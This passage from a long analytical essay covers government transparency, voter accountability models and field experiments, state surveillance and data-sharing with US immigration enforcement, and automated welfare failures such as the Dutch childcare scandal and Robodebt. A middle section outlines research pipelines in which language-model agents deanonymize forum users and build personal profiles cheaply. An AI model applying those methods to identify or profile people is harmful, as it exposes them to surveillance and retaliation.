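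Michener and colleagues, two of whom held posts in or alongside Mexico's transparency bodies, accept that a hostile president with a huge majority was the main cause of the institute's abolition, but they also think it had too few supporters. Its users were mostly professionals, and by 2019 only 3.6 percent of Mexicans had ever filed a request. It exposed one scandal after another, but prosecutors rarely punished anyone, so people could reasonably doubt its usefulness. The institute eventually ran workshops in poorer communities, where people used requests to get mosquito fumigation and scholarships, but by 2022 these had reached only 2,931 people in a country of about 130 million.

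### Published but incomprehensible

According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the emperor Caligula imposed new taxes without publishing them. When people demanded to see the law, he had it posted in tiny letters in a narrow place where nobody could copy it. Modern governments rarely do this on purpose, but a rule that runs to hundreds of technical pages can have much the same effect.

In *Incomprehensible!* (2019), the law professor Wendy Wagner, writing with Will Walker, argues that American law encourages disclosures that are hard to understand. Many legal programmes are based on the assumption that more information is always better, and they punish people for leaving something out but not for being unclear. An agency that omits a study from its explanation of a rule may lose in court, whereas one that buries the study in thousands of pages is fairly safe. Companies have a similar incentive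 to send regulators more technical material than anyone else can check. This saves the writer effort or gives them an advantage, but leaves the reader with more work. The people who still read everything tend to be paid to do so, mostly by the industries that the rules regulate.

Legislators have the same problem. *Machine Learning Could Make Government More Incomprehensible*, an article in The Regulatory Review by the engineer and political scientist Martin Murillo, cites Wagner's point that Congress's procedures don't require bills to be comprehensible to the members who vote on them. It also cites a press investigation which found that American states had passed more than 2,100 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copied from texts written by outside groups. The full text of these laws was public, including that of the "Asbestos Transparency Act", which was the work of companies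 that wanted to make it harder for asbestos victims to claim compensation.

Wagner and Walker would hold whoever knows more responsible for making the information understandable. This seems right where the writer benefits from complexity, but some rules are complicated because they account for differences in people's circumstances. A one-page benefits law would be easy to read, but it would probably treat a widow with three children the same as a student living with his parents.

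### When there is no document to ask for

Freedom of information laws depend on officials leaving written records. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, there may be notes, emails to a supervisor and a manual of instructions. A requester can ask for these and work out what happened. If a machine-learning model scores the application instead, the file may contain the applicant's data and a score, but no explanation of how the data led to the score.

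The law helps the requester little because it covers only existing records. The US Supreme Court held in 1975 that FOIA does not require agencies to write explanations they would not otherwise have to write. A requester can't use it to require the agency to explain why the model gave a low score, or to run the model again with a different income to see what changes. The agency might hold the model, but most requesters could learn nothing from its millions of numerical parameters. If the agency has since updated the model, the version that made the decision may no longer exist.

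Exemptions can also keep information about an AI model secret. A company that sold the model can call it a trade secret, and its training data may contain other people's private information. Agencies can also say that disclosure would reveal law enforcement techniques, a ground that already makes up 23 percent of the exemptions they cite. Mexico's new law lets authorities withhold information if disclosing it would endanger the functioning of "technological systems" that the federal government develops, buys or operates. That wording could cover almost any AI system, and ARTICLE 19 complains that authorities can use it without proving that disclosure would cause harm.

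Requests are still useful for getting the documents around a model, such as contracts, test results, instructions to staff and complaints. These can show that an agency bought a system that failed its tests, or told caseworkers never to override it. But people have to know that a system exists before they can request its documents, which is one reason some governments now keep public registers of algorithms. Murillo adds that publishing a model's code and data would not help much if the law it applies is unintelligible. An applicant would then have to understand both the model and the law to tell whether the decision was wrong.

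## What citizens must see to hold officials to account

For most people, the main way to act on what they learn about an official is to vote. Political economists therefore treat voters as principals and politicians as their agents. Robert Barro modelled elections this way in 1973. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) added that voters see results, such as economic growth, but can't tell how much comes from the politician's effort and how much from luck.

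### How accurate the voters' signal has to be

A simple model shows how much voters need to see. An official either works or doesn't. Working leaves the official worse off by *c*, and another term is worth *R* to them. Voters get a signal of whether the official worked, perhaps from the news or the state of the roads, and it is right with probability *q*. They re-elect the official only if the signal indicates that the official worked.

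An official who works gets a good signal with probability *q*, and so can expect *qR* − *c*. An official who doesn't work gets a good signal only when the signal is wrong, and can expect (1 − *q*)*R*. Working pays if *qR* − *c* is at least (1 − *q*)*R*, which simplifies to:

(2*q* − 1)*R* ≥ *c*

Suppose *R* is 10 and *c* is 4. Then 2*q* − 1 must be at least 0.4, so *q* must be at least 0.7.

| Accuracy (*q*) | What the official gains by working, before the cost of 4 | Does the official work? | Official's chance of re-election |
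|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | No | 40% |
| 0.7 | 4 | Only just | 70% |
| 0.8 | 6 | Yes | 80% |
| 0.9 | 8 | Yes | 90% |
| 1.0 | 10 | Yes | 100% |

As accuracy falls from 1 to 0.7, the official keeps working, but voters dismiss more hard-working officials by mistake. Just below 0.7, the official stops working altogether. Voters could make up for a poor signal by making office more attractive, but a term would have to be worth 20 instead of 10 at *q* = 0.6, and 40 at *q* = 0.55. Politicians also delegate much of their work to civil servants and, increasingly, to AI systems, which makes it even harder for voters to tell who did what.

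An official whom voters can't see keeps a surplus, a salary for work not done, just as the farmer did when the ruler had a poor signal. Better information helps the side that can dismiss the other, so it hurts the farmer but helps the voter. Voters are in a weaker position than the ruler, though, because the ruler could also offer a bonus and could act alone, while voters have only their votes and need many other people to vote the same way.

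Voters also have to decide how good a result to demand. In Ferejohn's model, a politician who has bad luck and faces a high standard gives up, because meeting it would take too much effort. Ferejohn concluded that voters should keep the same standard from one term to the next. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in Ferejohn's mathematics and showed that voters do better by becoming more lenient over time, since politicians work harder now if they can look forward to easier terms later. In their simplest case, a politician's chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and eventually rises to about 68 percent. So a high re-election rate among long-serving politicians doesn't necessarily mean that voters have lost control of them.

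Politicians in Ferejohn's model are all alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out a threat to replace one. Real politicians differ in ability and beliefs, so sensible voters will choose whoever seems likely to do best next term, even if that means keeping an incumbent who did little in the last one. Politicians know this and try to look like the kind of person voters want, and extra information can then do harm.

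### When seeing more makes things worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, working paper 2002, journal article 2005) distinguishes between seeing what an official did and seeing how it turned out. Suppose an official who runs a public pension fund must decide whether the market is about to change. In Prat's numerical example, half of officials are able, and a change is coming half the time. Able officials always spot a coming change, but when none is coming, they do no better than a coin toss. The other officials are always guessing.

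If the public sees only whether the decision turned out well, officials do best by following their own judgement. They are right five times out of eight, and a success raises the chance that the official is competent from 50 percent to 60 percent. If the public can also see the fund's trades, an official who leaves the fund alone looks like someone who can't spot a change. So every official reorganizes the fund, whatever they think, and is right only half the time. The public learns nothing about who is competent, because everyone does the same thing.

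Prat uses this result to explain why many freedom of information laws exempt documents written before a decision. It's a reasonable argument for letting officials deliberate in private, but a poor one for hiding contracts or payments, because the officials in the model want only to seem able and have no opportunity to steal. Theft is the main reason people want to see the accounts. Prat also found that revealing actions is safer when people can see outcomes clearly, since a bad outcome is then more likely to expose an official who was bluffing.

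In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) show that knowing exactly which policy a politician chose can leave voters worse off. Suppose some mayors want to sell all of a city's parks, and residents can't tell which ones. If residents notice only roughly how pleasant the city is, such a mayor might sell a few parks and hope that people blame something else. If residents can see every sale, selling even one park reveals what the mayor wants, so there is no point in stopping at a few. A mayor who cares little about re-election will sell them all now, while one who cares a lot will wait until after winning another term to sell them all.

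In their model, if half of all politicians are extremists, an extremist whom voters can watch gives up on re-election when the next term matters less than 40 percent as much as the current one. For example, if the next term matters a quarter as much and extremists want a policy moderately far from what voters want, their formulas imply that voters lose about 15 percent more from bad policy when they can see it than when they can't.

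Officials may also work less when voters can see how hard they work, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. A mediocre council leader who works late can pass for a talented one if residents see only finished projects. If residents can also see the hours, they will credit the results to hard work rather than talent. If they care only about talent, working late then won't win the leader their votes. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, describe a related trade-off. An official who gets on badly with the civil service can make up for it by supervising staff closely. This improves government but makes it harder for voters to tell such officials from those whom staff help willingly.

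Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that we can't judge how well a democracy works from surveys of how much voters know, because politicians change their behaviour in response to what voters can see. They don't conclude that voters should know less, since voters in their model gain from information under other assumptions about how much the future matters. We need to look at what happens when real voters learn more.

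### Evidence from elections

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place. They found that the municipality of São Francisco do Conde had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The builder had no construction experience and had given the mayor a flat. The government sent the audit reports to prosecutors and local legislatures, and released summaries online and to the media.

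Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 first-term mayors. Because a lottery decided when the auditors came, they could compare mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. On average, releasing an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But when auditors had found two violations, releasing the audit before the election cut that chance by 7 percentage points, or 17 percent. With three violations, it cut the chance by almost 14 points.

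Local radio made the effects stronger. In places with one station, a report of two violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, and a report of none raised it by 17. Voters apparently expected some corruption, so they punished mayors who were more corrupt than they had thought and rewarded those who were less corrupt. But the lottery didn't determine which mayors were corrupt or which towns had a radio station. Ferraz and Finan's results held up when they allowed for differences in education, population and political competition, but towns with radio may have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

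The largest test of voter information had much less encouraging results. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports six similar randomized trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, planned in another country, was not completed. The research teams committed in advance to publishing whatever they found. In each trial, they privately gave individual voters accurate information about an incumbent politician within two months of an election, by flyer, text message or video. The information covered matters such as misspent money, public services and work in parliament.

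Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19), and bad news raised it by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The researchers tried 18,886 combinations of reasonable choices about how to analyse the data, and fewer than 1 percent showed a significant effect on how people voted.

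Voters had plenty to learn, since their earlier opinions of politicians were almost unrelated to the politicians' performance. But the information didn't noticeably change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort. In terms of the simple model, the campaigns may never have improved the signal that voters acted on, so we can learn little from them about what a better signal would do.

*The Effect of Sustained Transparency on Electoral Accountability* (Grossman, Michelitch and Prato, 2020) tested whether information works better when it arrives throughout a politician's term. A Ugandan organization, ACODE, gave district councillors an annual score out of 100 for how well they performed their legal duties. It presented all the scores to local politicians and party leaders, but these presentations reached few voters. ACODE also publicized the scores of a randomly chosen half of 396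 councillors through hundreds of community meetings in 2013 and 2014, posters, and an offer of updates by text message. These councillors knew in advance that their voters would see the scores.

In the 2016 election, the meetings lowered the chance of re-election by 9.4 percentage points for councillors with below-median scores and raised it by 6.3 points for the rest. These effects are large, but with fewer than 400 councillors, neither is statistically significant. Among low scorers who had won their party's nomination, the chance fell by more than 31 points. This fall was significant, but the group is smaller, and the programme may have changed who was in it by affecting who won nominations. The scores also date from after the programme began, so it may have affected who counted as a low scorer. The study is promising evidence that sustained disclosure works, but it is weaker than the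 evidence from the trials that found no effect.

### Why the results differ

The findings from the Brazilian audits and the coordinated trials conflict less than they seem to, because Ferraz and Finan measured whether mayors won, while Dunning and colleagues measured how individuals said they had voted. A shift of 2 percentage points can decide a close race, and the trials can't rule out an effect of that size. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor lost by 200 votes after the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen in the city centre.

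Differences in how information reached voters probably explain much of the rest. In one of the coordinated trials, in Brazil, researchers privately told each voter whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts, which was similar to what the federal audits revealed. A radio broadcast reaches a whole town at once, and listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too, which makes it easier to turn against a mayor together. Researchers in three of the coordinated trials also gave out information in public. Together, these trials found a large effect for good news, though most of it came from one study.

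Radio is less useful to voters if the mayor controls it. In *Information and electoral accountability*, a review for the International Growth Centre, Grossman, Humphreys and Mueller (2019) cite research showing that Brazilian incumbents who controlled local stations won more votes. They find stronger evidence for independent media and official audits than for small campaigns just before an election, but caution that very few randomized experiments have tested media coverage.

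Voters also have to believe what they hear. Brazil's federal auditors were hired through competitive exams, and parties and reporters could watch the lottery that chose which towns they audited. This may have made voters more likely to believe the findings, but a lack of credibility probably doesn't explain why the other trials failed. Several of them also used independent audits, and the information had no more effect on people who trusted the source than on people who didn't.

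Timing matters because voters can choose only from the candidates on the ballot. Michelitch, Grossman and Prato point out in *Regular and sustained information on incumbent performance improves electoral accountability* that news in the last weeks of a campaign comes too late for a new challenger to enter or for a party to drop a bad incumbent. In Uganda, the meetings brought in about one extra challenger where a low-scoring councillor's party was strong. But starting early isn't always enough. Another Ugandan project scored members of parliament for five years, and areas where people received the scores were no more likely than other areas to re-elect the higher-scoring members.

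Politicians can also use the time before an election to protect themselves. Philippine politicians responded to critical information by buying more votes. In Puerto Rico, mayors reduced corruption when auditors came the year before an election but not when they came the year after. They seem to have cared about audits mainly when voters could soon act on the findings.

### Information without the power to punish

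The simple model assumed that a bad signal always cost the official the next election. In practice, a bad official may survive because the party dominates the district, because there is no decent challenger or because the count is dishonest. Let *d* be the chance that a bad signal actually leads to the official's removal. The official then works only if:

*d*(2*q* − 1)*R* ≥ *c*

With *R* = 10 and *c* = 4 as before, an accuracy of 0.7 is enough only if voters always remove an official after a bad signal. At an accuracy of 0.9, they must remove the official at least half the time after a bad signal. If they do so less than 40 percent of the time, the official won't work even if voters see everything.

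The Ugandan scorecards fit this pattern. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) found that the community meetings made councillors perform better during their term, but only where the margin of victory had been less than 22 percentage points. Councillors in safer seats faced the same publicity and didn't improve. In Brazil, voters could not remove a mayor who was already in a final term, however many of them heard the audit report on the radio. Reports were available for 669 municipalities, but Ferraz and Finan had to leave out nearly half of them because they could study only first-term mayors who were eligible to run again.

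Even when voters can't punish anyone, information can help them choose between new candidates. It can also reach people with other powers, such as the prosecutors who received Brazil's audits, though Mexico's transparency institute found that prosecutors don't always act on it. Exposing corruption can even discourage voters. In an experiment in Mexico that Grossman, Humphreys and Mueller describe, voters who learned about corruption gave the incumbent party fewer votes, but challengers didn't gain because turnout also changed. In a safe seat, finding a credible challenger may do more to make a councillor work than publishing another year of scores.

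## How AI helps institutions read society

Voters usually have to judge officials on little evidence, while officials often hold more data about people than any staff could read. AI is useful to officials mainly because it can read that data.

An institution can go from raw data to a decision about someone in five steps. It collects data, buys more from companies, links records about the same person, infers things the person never disclosed, and then acts. Computers have helped with collection and linking for decades. AI has changed inference the most, which makes the data from the earlier steps more valuable.

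### Reading without a form

Earlier states had to standardize society before they could read it. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between "thin" and "thick" descriptions. A thin description gives a fact without its context, such as how many days a patient spent in hospital. A thick one also covers what the illness meant for the patient's work and family. People have always written thick descriptions, but only other people could make sense of them, so institutions that dealt with millions of people relied on thin ones.

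Language models can now process ordinary writing in bulk, and similar models handle speech and images. A benefits office could search every letter, phone call and caseworker's note for signs that a claimant lives with an undeclared partner, without designing a new form. Kommers and colleagues hope that institutions will use this ability to take account of what people care about. But their position paper describes what institutions could do rather than what any has done.

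The office still has to simplify each case, but it can wait until it decides whether to pay the claim. People filling in a form can at least see what information the office needs, while someone who writes a letter to an office that uses a language model can't tell which details will count.

### Collecting and buying

Alston and Carugati use Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, to show how fast data collection can grow. The company has installed about 90,000 licence-plate cameras in some 6,000 municipalities. They record roughly 20 billion plates a month in a network that users can search nationally. No comprehensive federal law governs these cameras, and the first comprehensive state law, in Oregon, took effect only in March 2026.

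Governments get most of their mass surveillance data from private companies, according to *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026). The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution often requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's belongings or phone, but agencies can avoid this requirement by buying data that a company has already collected. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, has bought such data to find people. Alston and Carugati cite 2022 research that found ICE could locate three out of four American adults through utility records. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the bureau buys Americans' data from brokers and intends to continue.

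In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate didn't take it up.

### Inferring what nobody disclosed

People reveal more in ordinary writing than they intend to. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer traits such as age, sex, income and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, guessed right about 85 percent of the time on its first try, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre used by drivers in Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which suggests an age between 45 and 50. The researchers judged most answers against labels assigned by human readers, so the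 accuracy figure partly measures agreement with other people's guesses.

By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing traits to naming people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave it to the agent, which could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67 percent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. For nearly all the others, it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

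Lermen and colleagues also built a system that can search much larger sets of candidates. It has four stages:

1. A language model extracts clues from each account, such as the writer's job, interests and style.
2. The system turns these clues into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A model compares the likeliest candidates in detail and picks one.
4. The system scores its confidence in the match, and makes a guess only if the score is high enough.

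At a threshold where 99 percent of its guesses were right, the system matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An adaptation of a technique once used to identify Netflix users from their film ratings matched 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from the detailed comparison in the third stage, without which the system matched only 4.4 percent.

These results probably overstate how many anonymous people the system could identify, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. On a harder task, matching Reddit users' accounts across different film communities, the system found only 2.8 percent of matches at the same precision. Most of the tests also assumed that each account had a match among the candidates, and an investigator who can't assume this will make more false matches. But the agent also appears to have identified 9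 of the 33 scientists it was tested on from interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had published with redactions to protect their identities. It made two wrong guesses.

An institution that already has someone's name can learn much more about them. In *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent used public web pages to build profiles that were over 90 percent accurate, in under 10 minutes and for less than $3 each. It combines facts that seem harmless on their own. For example, a student posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the name hidden, and in another post praises the food near campus. The site shows which city the student is posting from, and that city has only one university. The conference's public list of papers then reveals the student's name.

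Lermen and colleagues think models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator and make the work cheaper. But a large enough fall in cost changes whom an institution can investigate. At $3 each, profiling every adult in the United States would cost about $800 million, which a large federal agency could afford. Many profiles would be sparse because their subjects post little online, though a government could add its own records.

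### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on what a government gains by acting on such information comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

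It is hard to show that facial recognition reduced protest, because governments buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not whether they have a grievance. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. This evidence is indirect, and those places may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. Still, it suggests that a government that can identify protesters has less to fear from them and less need to ask for people's consent.

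The purchases also helped the companies. After winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software over two years and became more likely to export.

Private institutions act on facial recognition too. Madison Square Garden, a venue in New York, has used it to keep out certain lawyers.

### Joining up American records

The US government has long kept records about the same person in separate agencies. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against these "information silos". The order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, as far as the law allows. It gave agency heads 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered this access. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that gets federal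 money, including data held by third parties.

The government's main reason is that separate records hide fraud and mistakes. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), cites an estimated $236 billion in improper payments in the 2023 fiscal year, 74 percent of them overpayments. Some of the money went to dead people, which an agency can't easily prevent if another agency holds the death records. In January 2025 the Treasury said that five months of access to Social Security's full death records had prevented or recovered $31 million. That is a real benefit but tiny compared with the $236 billion, which also includes payments with poor paperwork.

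POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objects to the order, arguing that agencies restrict access to their records to prevent misuse. The order is about waste and fraud, but the fiercest disputes have been over giving data to immigration enforcement, mostly under separate agreements.

The IRS made one such agreement with ICE. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that in July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asked about, but the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the block, and Judge Cornelia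 Pillard criticized a process that "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The case isn't over, because the order is a preliminary injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* describes the court as finding that the arrangement "likely" breaks the law.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how hard it can be to take data back. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed Medicaid officials to give ICE the addresses and some other details of immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and another on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens.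 ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data company whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport.

Chhabria paused the sharing in May. In July the government admitted that Medicaid officials had mistakenly sent ICE the larger file a second time. ICE deleted that copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data. In September Chhabria ordered the government and 22 states to agree on what his limits should cover, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

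Judges have reached different conclusions about other records:

- **Welfare records.** Judge James Boasberg refused to block access by the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, as Moore (2026) reports in *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*.
- **Other aid records.** A New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.
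- **Voter rolls.** In October 2026 a judge in Washington, D.C., struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter data to check against immigration databases, as reported in Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

Tax records had strong protection because Congress specifically restricted the IRS after Watergate. The safety of people's information therefore depends partly on which agency holds it. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that the more general Privacy Act of 1974 needs to cover more and have independent oversight. The Medicaid case suggests that judges should be careful about waiting for proof of irreparable harm, since by the time people can prove it, nobody may be able to find all the copies of their data.

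### Why the ratchet turns one way

Alston and Carugati give three reasons why legal corrections fail to reverse the ratchet they describe.

Checks on government surveillance come late. Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in October 2001, and by 2006 the government was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned the details only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, after a secret court had renewed the programme more than 30 times. Congress replaced it with a narrower one in 2015, but that didn't undo what officials had already done with the records.

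Corrections also usually apply only to future collection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited police access to mobile phone location records, but the police kept the records they already had. And data spreads to agencies that a rule doesn't cover. A lawsuit in Oregon alleges that the state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years, despite a state law that limits cooperation with them.

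Courts and legislatures can also protect privacy too strongly. But Alston and Carugati point out that a government can easily reverse this mistake by collecting data again, whereas data collected under an overly loose rule remains after the rule is tightened. So even if lawmakers make both mistakes equally often, the state will tend to see more over time.

They write opacity at time *t* as *O*(*t*). A ratchet means that opacity falls:

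d*O*/d*t* < 0

They think the constitutional problem arises when the fall also speeds up, so that corrections can't keep pace:

d²*O*/d*t*² < 0

This is a stylized model, and nobody has a measure of opacity precise enough to test it. The American examples are good evidence that opacity has fallen, but whether the fall is accelerating is a matter of judgement.

The Medicaid files and the tax records both fit the argument well. In the tax case, the court acted fairly quickly, but ICE had already received tens of thousands of addresses. Some data does lose its value, though. People move, so an address from 2025 will be of little use to ICE in 2035. Data about a person's face, family ties and medical history stays useful much longer.

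Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including messages from Americans who write to them. Congress had given the law an expiry date, so the power would end unless majorities voted to renew it. In June 2026 the House failed to pass even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law lapsed.

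Collection continued after the law expired because a court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection continue until that runs out, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the anoni.net community. The government has asked Congress to restore the law. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, or whether to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes using the defence bill. An expiry date seems to be one of the few corrections that can counter the ratchet, though this one took effect slowly and Congress may yet reverse it.

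### When being seen helps

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send cash to people the pandemic had made poorer, but it had no register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government used phone records instead. Researchers used satellite images and other data to find the poorest areas. They surveyed several thousand phone users about their living conditions, then trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The programme paid the people the model ranked as poorest in those areas.

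The model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. But the researchers estimated that it excluded 9 to 35 percent more than a full register of households would have. So AI helped a state that had no good records, but a register would have worked better if Togo had been able to build one in time. People also needed access to a phone to get the money, and those without one may be among the poorest.

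AI can also catch fraud. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it prevent or recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. But searching a whole population for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of a million benefit claimants are cheating, and a model catches 90 percent of the cheats but also flags 5 percent of honest claimants. It will flag 9,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people, so only about 15 percent of those it flags are cheating. This is tolerable if a person checks each case carefully, but not if the office stops payments without checking.

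Supporters of surveillance often skip this kind of calculation. Schneier and Cohn write that the national security agencies have never published a full cost-benefit analysis of mass surveillance, and that Flock counts a hit in its database as a solved crime.

Linking databases can't supply facts that none of them contain. KFF, a health research group quoted in Fortune (2026), doubted that anyone could identify immigrants without lawful status in the Medicaid data if the government's version resembles the one researchers use. In that case, ICE would have addresses for millions of people without knowing which of them it could deport, and any immigration status a model assigned them would be a guess.

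People also change their behaviour when they know who will see their records. Experts warned that immigrant families might avoid medical care if Medicaid passed their details to ICE. If families do stay away, health officials will know less about their illnesses, and ICE will have fewer current addresses.

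## Why automated decisions are hard for the governed to read

To challenge an automated decision, people have to find out what rule the system applied, what facts it used and who is responsible. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons this is difficult. Institutions often keep algorithms secret to protect a product, stop people from cheating or avoid embarrassment. Most people can't read code, so publishing it would do little to help them. And even experts with full access struggle to explain some models, which combine a great many variables in ways that nobody chose. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits without relying on the loops and strokes a person would describe.

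A court can order an agency to release documents, and an expert can read code for the public, but neither can make a complex model simpler. An agency with something to hide therefore benefits if people believe its systems are too complex to explain. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that complexity is a weaker excuse than it seems. Even if nobody can trace how a model reaches its results, its owner can disclose what the designers built it to predict and what data they trained it on. Designers may also choose an inscrutable model when a transparent one would work nearly as well.

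In two of the best-documented failures of automated government, most of the harm came from rules that an official could have explained in a sentence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, if they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, the authority demanded back all of the benefit rather than the part they couldn't account for. A parent who was a few hundred euros short could owe tens of thousands.

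From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no explanation of the scores. Even a legal right to reasons would have been hard to satisfy, since the staff handling the cases didn't know them.

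Parents learned even less. Officials asked them for more evidence without saying what was missing, and many parents who sent everything they had still lost the benefit. When some parents finally got their own files in 2019, officials had blacked out most of the pages.

A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the authority had stopped payments to many families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman investigated and in 2017 recommended compensation. Two members of parliament and two journalists, one at the newspaper Trouw and one at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, kept asking questions for years. The authority's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had warned in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but the memo became public only in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government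 resigned a month later. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the state has since recognized roughly 40,000 as victims and offers each at least €30,000.

The model influenced which parents faced an investigation, and its use of citizenship was discriminatory. But the all-or-nothing rule didn't come from the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parents could easily have understood the rule if someone had told them about it before they claimed.

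### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the agency piloted the scheme that became known as Robodebt, and in 2016 it expanded it. The scheme compared the income people had reported with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

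Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and calculates a debt. The method is accurate only for people with a steady income, which most people who claim benefits for part of a year don't have.

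Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 such cases a year and could ask an employer for the missing figures. Under the scheme, the system could send 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The early letters asked people to confirm their income online without explaining that the system would otherwise use an average, and they left out the phone number of the team that dealt with these cases.

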